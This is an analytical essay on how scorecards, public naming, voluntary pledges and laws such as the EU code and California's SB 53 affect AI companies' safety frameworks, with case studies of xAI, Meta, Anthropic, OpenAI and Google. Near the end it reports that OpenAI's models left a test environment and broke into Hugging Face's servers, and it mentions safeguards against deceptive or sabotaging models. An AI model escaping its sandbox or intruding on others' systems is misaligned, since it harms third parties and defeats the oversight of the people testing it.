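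Much of this disagreement is reasonable, because the scorecards measure different things. A company can be open about how it builds a model without having a good plan for handling dangerous abilities. But the disagreement also lets companies advertise whichever result suits them, as they can with ESG ratings. IBM can cite its transparency, and OpenAI can cite its record on the White House commitments.

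Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on which evidence a scorecard counts. SaferAI puts Meta ahead, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead, at 20% to 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks it higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at the frameworks, where Meta made more explicit promises about studying how its models could cause harm and monitoring them after release. The other two scorecards also counted things such as safety research, where Google DeepMind has a stronger record.

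Raters can draw opposite conclusions from the same company's changes. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind's updated framework as progress because it now covers manipulation and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. SaferAI deducted points because the company's wording had become less precise. A framework can become both broader and vaguer, and a single overall score can't show which of these changes occurred.

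## What individual AI companies did after being named

Dates can narrow down what prompted a company to act, but a grade that changes once or twice a year can't show the cause. If a company publishes a missing document days after journalists report its absence, the coverage may well have been the cause. Coverage that came after the document can't have prompted its publication, although the company may have published it for fear of such coverage.

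Two other clues are whether the company fixed the exact fault critics had pointed out and how people inside the company explain the decision. Neither is conclusive, because a company may act for several reasons and mention only the most flattering. The cases below are also only those that became public. Outsiders would probably never know if a company quietly fixed a problem after a private email, or ignored the email.

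### The last eight days before the Seoul deadline

Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories seem to have published a framework in the eight days up to the deadline of 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February. METR's list from that March, which appears to be in order of publication, puts G42 and Cohere between those two, and Amazon and xAI after them.

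| When the framework came out | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| Not on METR's list in March 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, and the doubtful cases of IBM and Samsung |

The companies had almost nine months, so this bunching is good evidence that a shared deadline gets companies to produce documents, whatever their reasons for caring about it.

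Many of the documents were weak. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic. If all six companies with an F were among the ten signatories that fell short, the other four, probably including Meta and xAI, had published something incomplete. The group found even OpenAI's and Microsoft's risk thresholds vague.

Naming the late companies achieved much less than the deadline had. In both March and December 2025, METR listed the same six signatories, including two that had joined after the Seoul summit, as having published no framework. Over those nine months, the only late company to make clear progress was xAI, which replaced its draft with a finished version.

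Part of the difference is a selection effect. Most companies that were willing to publish had done so by the deadline, which left the least willing on the list, much like the tax debtors who had already ignored official demands. METR also published its list as a web page, without a campaign. But some officials did notice the Midas Project's tracker, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

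### xAI's late framework

xAI's draft left some of the most important decisions for later. For a test of whether a model could help with practical virology, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version.

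xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for completing its safety framework, and the Midas Project pointed this out. Wiggers (2025) reported the lapse for TechCrunch on 13 May in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, and other outlets followed. In July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). xAI (2025) completed the framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

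The press coverage may have helped, since xAI published the document that critics had said was missing. But it did so three months after the May articles, so they are unlikely to have prompted it on their own. The criticism of Grok 4 came closer to the publication date, as did 2 August, when the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply to new models. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code.

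The finished version replaced the blanks with numbers that were not very demanding. xAI would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. To limit misuse, xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden requests. An update to the same critique on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the company had not said whether its model met this limit.

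xAI soon broke its own policy, according to The Information. AI Lab Watch had noticed that a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, did not comply when xAI released it shortly after adopting the framework. The dispute seems to have been about the honesty limit, which xAI did not apply to the coding model although the framework made no exception for one. Nobody could have caught this while the threshold was still "X%", so even a weak document gave outsiders something to check.

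xAI's later revisions came shortly before legal deadlines. xAI (2025) issued a new framework on 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. xAI (2026) revised it again on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. That revision used terms from the EU code.

Naming may therefore have helped get xAI to comply on paper, but there is little sign that the company changed its conduct. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey that year. It may have decided that cooperating did little for its reputation, or it may have had other priorities.

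### Mistral and Zhipu

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have repeatedly been listed as laggards, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either in June 2026. Being named had not led either company to visibly change its conduct in a way that would make up for this.

Cohere published a framework that later scored only 8% on SaferAI's criteria, and Magic, a small developer that joined after the Seoul summit, published one too, so the effort of writing a framework can't be the main obstacle. Mistral could presumably have written something similar in a few weeks. It might have judged that a thin document would attract more criticism than none, which Tingley and Tomz's survey on climate pledges suggests can happen.

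Mistral has given a partial explanation. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the institute's approach penalises companies that let others download their models. Mistral said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model, so they can build in the controls they need. It added that leaving safety to a few companies working in private is itself a risk.

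This is a reasonable objection to some of the institute's indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, because Meta published one while offering its leading models for download. A company that can't control a model after release arguably has more reason to say beforehand what would make the model too dangerous to release.

Z.ai may lose little by ignoring a foreign list, because its most important audience is probably the Chinese government. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that voluntary self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. The institute's 2026 reviewers were more critical, and said that leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

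Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, but Mistral did not. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he saw responses from more than half of them as a sign that they care. Tegmark is in a position to hear about such discussions, but he also has an obvious interest in believing that the survey works. Answering questions is also much easier than adopting a framework, which Z.ai has not done.

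### OpenAI's exit agreements and Google's late report

The quickest response to exposure concerned employment contracts. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI began telling former employees that it was releasing them from these clauses. It later published its full whistleblowing policy. As of July 2025, no other company in the Future of Life Institute's index had done so, though the institute notes that OpenAI acted only after the press reports.

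This is the strongest evidence here that exposure had an effect. The company responded within days and addressed the exact complaint, and there is no obvious alternative explanation, such as a summit or legal deadline. The response also had a practical effect, because former employees could now speak without risking their equity.

But OpenAI had several reasons to give way that would not apply to most safety pledges. The people harmed were its own current and former staff, whom it could not easily ignore while competing for researchers. Releasing them took little effort and no new technology. The staff could also check the result themselves, because each of them knew whether they had received a release.

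OpenAI had made no public pledge about non-disparagement agreements, so the case shows what exposure can do but not that a pledge helps. The embarrassment also did not end such agreements elsewhere. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing one, saying this undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

Google's case is harder to interpret. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller report at the end of the month. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a public letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

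Google's report had already been public for four months when the letter appeared, so the letter can't have prompted it. Criticism from journalists and researchers in April may have, but Google could also have been working on the report all along. The Seoul text calls for companies to be open about how they carry out their promises but sets no deadline for reporting after a release, so Google could deny breaking the pledge while its critics insisted that it had. The report improved Google's compliance on paper, but the public had been using the model for weeks before outsiders could read about its risks.

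### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented case of backsliding, because several people involved have explained it at length. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026.

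Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes the hope that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked to safety. Campaigners rely on the same mechanism when they name companies, except that here the company sets the standard itself.

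Karnofsky believes this worked in one area. The policy required Anthropic to make it much harder for users to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation between many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks it would not have happened without something like the policy. After the company published a report on these safeguards, staff who considered loosening one would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

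Karnofsky is an employee defending the company's record, but he also admits he is unsure whether the safeguards were worth the effort. If his account is right, a public promise led the company to comply in substance even though hardly anyone outside could inspect the work.

The next level of safeguards was much harder to meet, because it was generally understood to require protecting model weights against theft by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds in about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this protection by then without pausing or slowing down drastically. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, describe the strictest level of such security as "currently not possible".

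Anthropic had changed its standards before the rewrite. In October 2024 the company disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard they had to meet. Anthropic lists these changes and its reasons for them on a public page (Anthropic, 2026). The reasons may be sound, but both changes made the policy easier to comply with.

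Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the larger change in 2026:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic could no longer demonstrate that the risk from biological weapons was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, so a pause might not have persuaded anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Anthropic could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

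Karnofsky adds that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But the pressure shows a weakness in promises that depend on a company's own tests, because the company can avoid a burdensome obligation by reading an ambiguous result favourably.

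In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
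| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, even though that is when competition is most likely to make companies cut corners.

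### What the critics said

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports this view and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it.

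Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always contained an exception for cases where competitors did not follow similar rules. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause. If employees used that impression to reassure critics or attract recruits, the company benefited from a stronger promise than the one it had written.

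Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, offer a more sympathetic criticism in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though their first reaction was rather negative. They argue that a promise to pause meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would damage a company's reputation more, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying the release will not cause the same outcry. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting.

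They became more positive on closer study, mainly because they think the published safety goals and risk reports add significant value and help make up for the changes. They were also less worried than others about losing the pause promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. But they think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seems to be doing less than its own argument implies it should.

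The criticism had some small effects. Anthropic says it clarified two passages in April 2026 after readers pointed them out. One clarification was that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Neither edit significantly changed the policy. Later that month, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Williams and Freund had complained that such reviews were required only in narrow circumstances, though Anthropic does not say their complaint prompted the change.

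Anthropic has not restored its promise to pause, despite criticism. The Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse the change, but still ranked it first in July 2026, with the same overall grade as before.

### Did laggards give the leaders an excuse?

Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Yet it concedes in the policy that no careful developer had so far paused and been overtaken by careless ones.

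The other leading companies made similar exceptions. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Meta's framework limited some security measures to what was commercially practicable, a condition more about its own business than its competitors'. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competitors' behaviour, but they allow companies to change their approach if they explain why.

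The dates make it unlikely that public lists of laggards caused Anthropic and Google to retreat. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google's condition was already in its framework when the Seoul deadline arrived. Both provisions therefore predate the first published list of companies that missed the deadline. OpenAI added its exception about two months after that list, so the list could have influenced it.

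Most of the companies on those lists are also not the ones that worry Anthropic. Inflection AI's lack of a framework gives Anthropic little reason to fear being overtaken. Karnofsky is concerned about companies close behind the leaders that would treat someone else's pause as an opportunity, but declines to name them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main competitors, had both published frameworks by the deadline.

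When most signatories fall short of their pledges, a company that weakens its own can more easily defend the change as adjusting to reality. A tracker that publicises those failures may unintentionally supply evidence for that defence.

But the same evidence could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's second conditional promise requires it to match its competitors' safety once it has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk. Anthropic can't easily inspect a competitor's safeguards, but a scorekeeper who records good practice as carefully as bad could supply that evidence. This would also make it harder for any of these companies to claim that nobody else is trying.

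Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these offers require several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to pause first, or said what would trigger a pause and who would decide when that had happened. An offer like this commits a company to nothing until everyone else accepts it, so it is weak evidence that the companies' pledges will last.

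### What naming costs the people who do it

Companies can also put pressure on their critics. On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man arrived at Tyler Johnston's home with legal documents from OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which tracked the Seoul commitments and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history.

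OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether competitors had funded or coordinated with its critics. Its subpoena demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaign groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston said he would happily have told the company that Musk did not fund him if it had asked.

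The group's record counts against the suspicion. Three months earlier, The Midas Project had publicised the deadline missed by Musk's own company, xAI. It had also said that xAI was so badly run that it made OpenAI look saintly.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin accused the company of intimidation, while its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. *OpenAI #15* (thezvi) argues that the demands went well beyond any link to Musk.

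OpenAI may have sincerely suspected a coordinated campaign, and companies in large lawsuits often demand more documents than they need. But a subpoena can harm a small organisation whatever the motive. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the case, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A group with one employee may also have to stop its other work to deal with lawyers.

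The subpoenas were probably not punishment for the Seoul tracker. Several of the groups had opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and Encode had campaigned for SB 53. The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition against the restructuring. But the same small groups often lobby, investigate and track companies' pledges, so legal pressure over one activity can interrupt the others.

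Subpoenaing a critic can also complicate later scoring. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, whose president, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. OpenAI could fairly question her impartiality, and readers can't check whether her grades differed from the other reviewers' because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the AI Lab Watch scorecard. The notice on the site's home page gave no reason, so there are no grounds for linking the decision to the subpoenas or to any company.

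The loss matters because so few people were doing this work. The Midas Project, which had one employee, noticed that xAI had missed its deadline. AI Lab Watch, also run by one person, noticed that xAI had broken the policy it eventually published. Journalists reported both lapses afterward. If campaigners want companies to expect years of checks on their promises, they will need monitoring groups that can survive a lawsuit or the departure of the person running them.

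## The EU Code of Practice and state laws: naming with legal force behind it

Unlike a one-person watchdog, a regulator can fine a company and make it hand over documents. AI developers now face both in the European Union and California, and will in New York and Illinois starting in January 2027. These laws require much the same things as the voluntary pledges, often from the same companies, so comparing the two gives a rough test of how much naming achieves without a law behind it.

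### What a signature is worth in Europe

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU has duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. If it signs, the European Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. If it doesn't sign, it has to report its own measures to the Commission's AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code. The Commission warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and model access, because officials will know less about how they comply.

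Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that observers expected signatories to face smaller fines too. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to interpret the code (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*).

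A company that doesn't sign the EU code still has to obey the AI Act, so it avoids much less than it would by staying out of a pledge with no legal force, such as the Seoul commitments. Its missing signature is therefore weaker evidence that it is neglecting safety.

The Commission said it would at first treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith, and it lets them withdraw at any time. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Four months is too short a period to show how strictly the Commission will use them.

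### Who signed, and who vanished from the list

The Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025 and said it would list the signatories publicly. About 26 companies signed, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer signed.

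Despite the legal incentives, eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories had not signed any part of the code by September 2026. Some may not offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the code's stricter rules may have deterred others.

Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were all still listed as signatories in September 2026, whereas American banks had left their climate alliance within weeks of an unfavourable election. The banks probably faced fiercer attacks, but they also had more to gain by leaving, because it freed them from the alliance's rules. An AI company that withdraws from the code still has to comply with the Act.

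Some smaller companies did disappear from the list of signatories. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU regulation, counted 29 signatories in February. The European Commission listed the same number in April, including xAI. By September, the Commission listed 22. Eight were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined.

The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. The eight companies may have withdrawn, or officials may have decided that the companies did not make general-purpose models and so had no reason to sign. None is a leading developer, so the change matters little for safety, but it does show a gap in the EU's record-keeping. The UN Global Compact publishes the names of members it expels, while the name of a company that leaves the EU code just disappears from the list. An outsider would have to compare old copies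 of the list to notice.

### Meta as a test case

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also argued that it would hold back European companies that wanted to build on advanced models.

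Meta has been the most prominent Western holdout ever since. Repeated naming in news reports and scorecards had not persuaded it to sign by September 2026.

Meta's safety documents did improve. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with a fuller safety framework that described risks in more detail, and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth.

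The change in rank makes the progress look larger than it was. Every company below Meta scored under 0.9 in July, and a D requires at least 1.0. If the grade boundaries were the same in December, Meta would have come fourth even with its July score.

Law probably best explains the fuller framework. California's SB 53 had required this kind of document since January, and the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expanded their frameworks over the same period. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had appeared on the same scorecard in December, still had no published framework in June. Mistral, which had been named repeatedly in other trackers, had none either. All of these companies had been criticised in public, but California's law has less power over companies based in China and France.

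That comparison is only suggestive, because all five companies that expanded their frameworks had already published one before SB 53 passed, so they were more willing from the start.

Mistral's position may also be better than it looks. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU code has signatories give the AI Office a framework when their models pose severe risks. Mistral signed the full code, so the office may have a framework from Mistral that scorekeepers can't see. If so, a law could improve a company's compliance without improving its grade.

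Meta's strategy explains its missing signature better than the law or public naming does. By August 2026 Meta had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) infers that Meta had come to see the European approach as sensible. A simpler explanation is that labelling became compulsory on 2 August, and Meta had already promised to mark AI-generated sound and images in the White House commitments of 2023.

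The White House has also named Meta publicly, urging it in June 2026 to submit its models for a voluntary review that OpenAI and Google had already joined, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Meta seems to sign pledges when they ask for something close to what it already does or will soon have to do, and it can tolerate being the only large American company missing from a list. Criticism may have added some pressure to improve the framework, but the timing can be explained without it.

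### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws take a different approach from the EU's. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it.

California came first. In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener added a disclosure requirement to his existing bill, SB 53, following recommendations from experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom (Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Penalties reach $1 million per violation (Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

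*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers also hoped to collect evidence about AI risks before writing stricter rules. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, however, told Fortune that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and be honest about it.

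American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's because all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

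Audits could uncover information that companies choose not to reveal, though outside audits in the chemical industry brought no detectable improvement. An auditor of an AI company would need to find out what happened when a safety framework conflicted with a launch.

The American fines are small for the biggest developers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, but the embarrassment of an official finding would probably hurt such a company more. If so, the law would also work partly through public naming, with the accusation coming from a more credible source.

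### The first complaints and lawsuits

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project saw no sign of these safeguards and accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

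OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

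SB 53 affected the dispute even without an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and a misleading statement about compliance can itself be a violation. A company accused of breaking a purely voluntary pledge can be much more careless in its reply. But the dispute also depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and was itself interpreting.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of its AI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint leaves less room for interpretation, because anyone can check whether a document is public.

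As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

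California's attorney general sued OpenAI, reportedly alleging public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Both grounds are older than any AI law. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and Wiener calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law focuses on catastrophes, defined as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Exposure of the attack may have changed the company's mind. A stricter law would also bind its competitors,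 which appeals to a company that feels singled out.

Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, even a state government has trouble getting the kind of information that scorekeepers request by questionnaire.

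In November, Public Citizen and three other campaign groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25% and cites a Google DeepMind paper on threats to humanity.

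This could discourage candour, much as heavier penalties do in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash. Executives have a reason to stop speaking frankly about risk if their remarks are used in lawsuits.

### Did penalties make the promises vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework can protect itself by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of loose wording even before the fines existed, with companies writing that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The researchers also point out that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

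Companies may have weakened some of their promises in response to the law, but the dates don't prove it. xAI loosened its wording in August 2025, six weeks after Wiener added the disclosure requirement to his bill. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project is a more direct example of a company defending a narrow reading of its promise when a broader one might have led to a fine.

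Yet the frameworks also became longer and more detailed. The Future of Life Institute says the expanded versions still have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical limits, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. So the laws may have led companies to cover more subjects without making firmer commitments on any of them.

Researchers could help settle this by using SaferAI's 65 criteria to score the last version of each framework before a law took effect and the first version after it. They would score the range of subjects and the firmness of the wording separately. If legal risk makes companies cautious, the score for range should rise and the score for firmness should fall.

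The EU's approach makes this kind of retreat harder because the code sets criteria that a framework has to meet, whereas California mostly enforces whatever the company has written. A developer that uses one framework for both places may therefore have to retain commitments that California alone would not have obtained. xAI's June 2026 revision, which borrowed terms from the EU code, is consistent with this.

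### Does naming need a law behind it?

Sceptics of naming can make a good case from this record. Despite repeated criticism, Z.ai did not publish a framework and Meta did not sign the EU code, while the companies most exposed to SB 53 expanded the documents it covers. Research on other industries is consistent with this. KLD's ratings had more effect on heavily regulated companies, and OSHA's press releases named companies that inspectors had just fined.

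Naming can also work without the threat of law. OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses within about a week of press reports, with no AI law or legal deadline approaching. Six companies also published frameworks in the last days before the Seoul deadline, almost a year before SB 53 took effect. The EU had already passed its AI Act by then, so there was a distant legal threat, but it is hard to think of an AI pledge since 2024 that wasn't made under a similar one.

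Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that the pledges made it easier to legislate. Companies had already written safety frameworks by the time California passed SB 53, so legislators could require them without inventing the format, and companies could hardly call the idea unworkable. The law then became a model for New York and Illinois.

Newsom vetoed a broader bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 as well. Lawmakers who borrow a pledge's text also borrow its gaps, and the existence of voluntary frameworks may have made a modest law seem sufficient, as the theory that pledges forestall regulation predicts. Nobody knows whether California would have passed a stronger law if companies had made no pledges.

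I think the second argument better explains what happened, but the first is a more useful guide to what comes next. Pledges and public pressure helped produce the documents, but getting companies to follow them seems to require someone who can penalize violations. Watchdogs still matter because officials can't read everything. The Midas Project made both of the SB 53 allegations described here, while the state had not publicly accused anyone of breaking that law.

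Governments still use pledges without enforcement. In September 2026 the White House announced a new AI pact. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes it as leaving enforcement to the companies. By mid-November, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic support it. Until it does, anyone checking whether companies are keeping the new pact will have to rely largely on journalists and scorekeepers.
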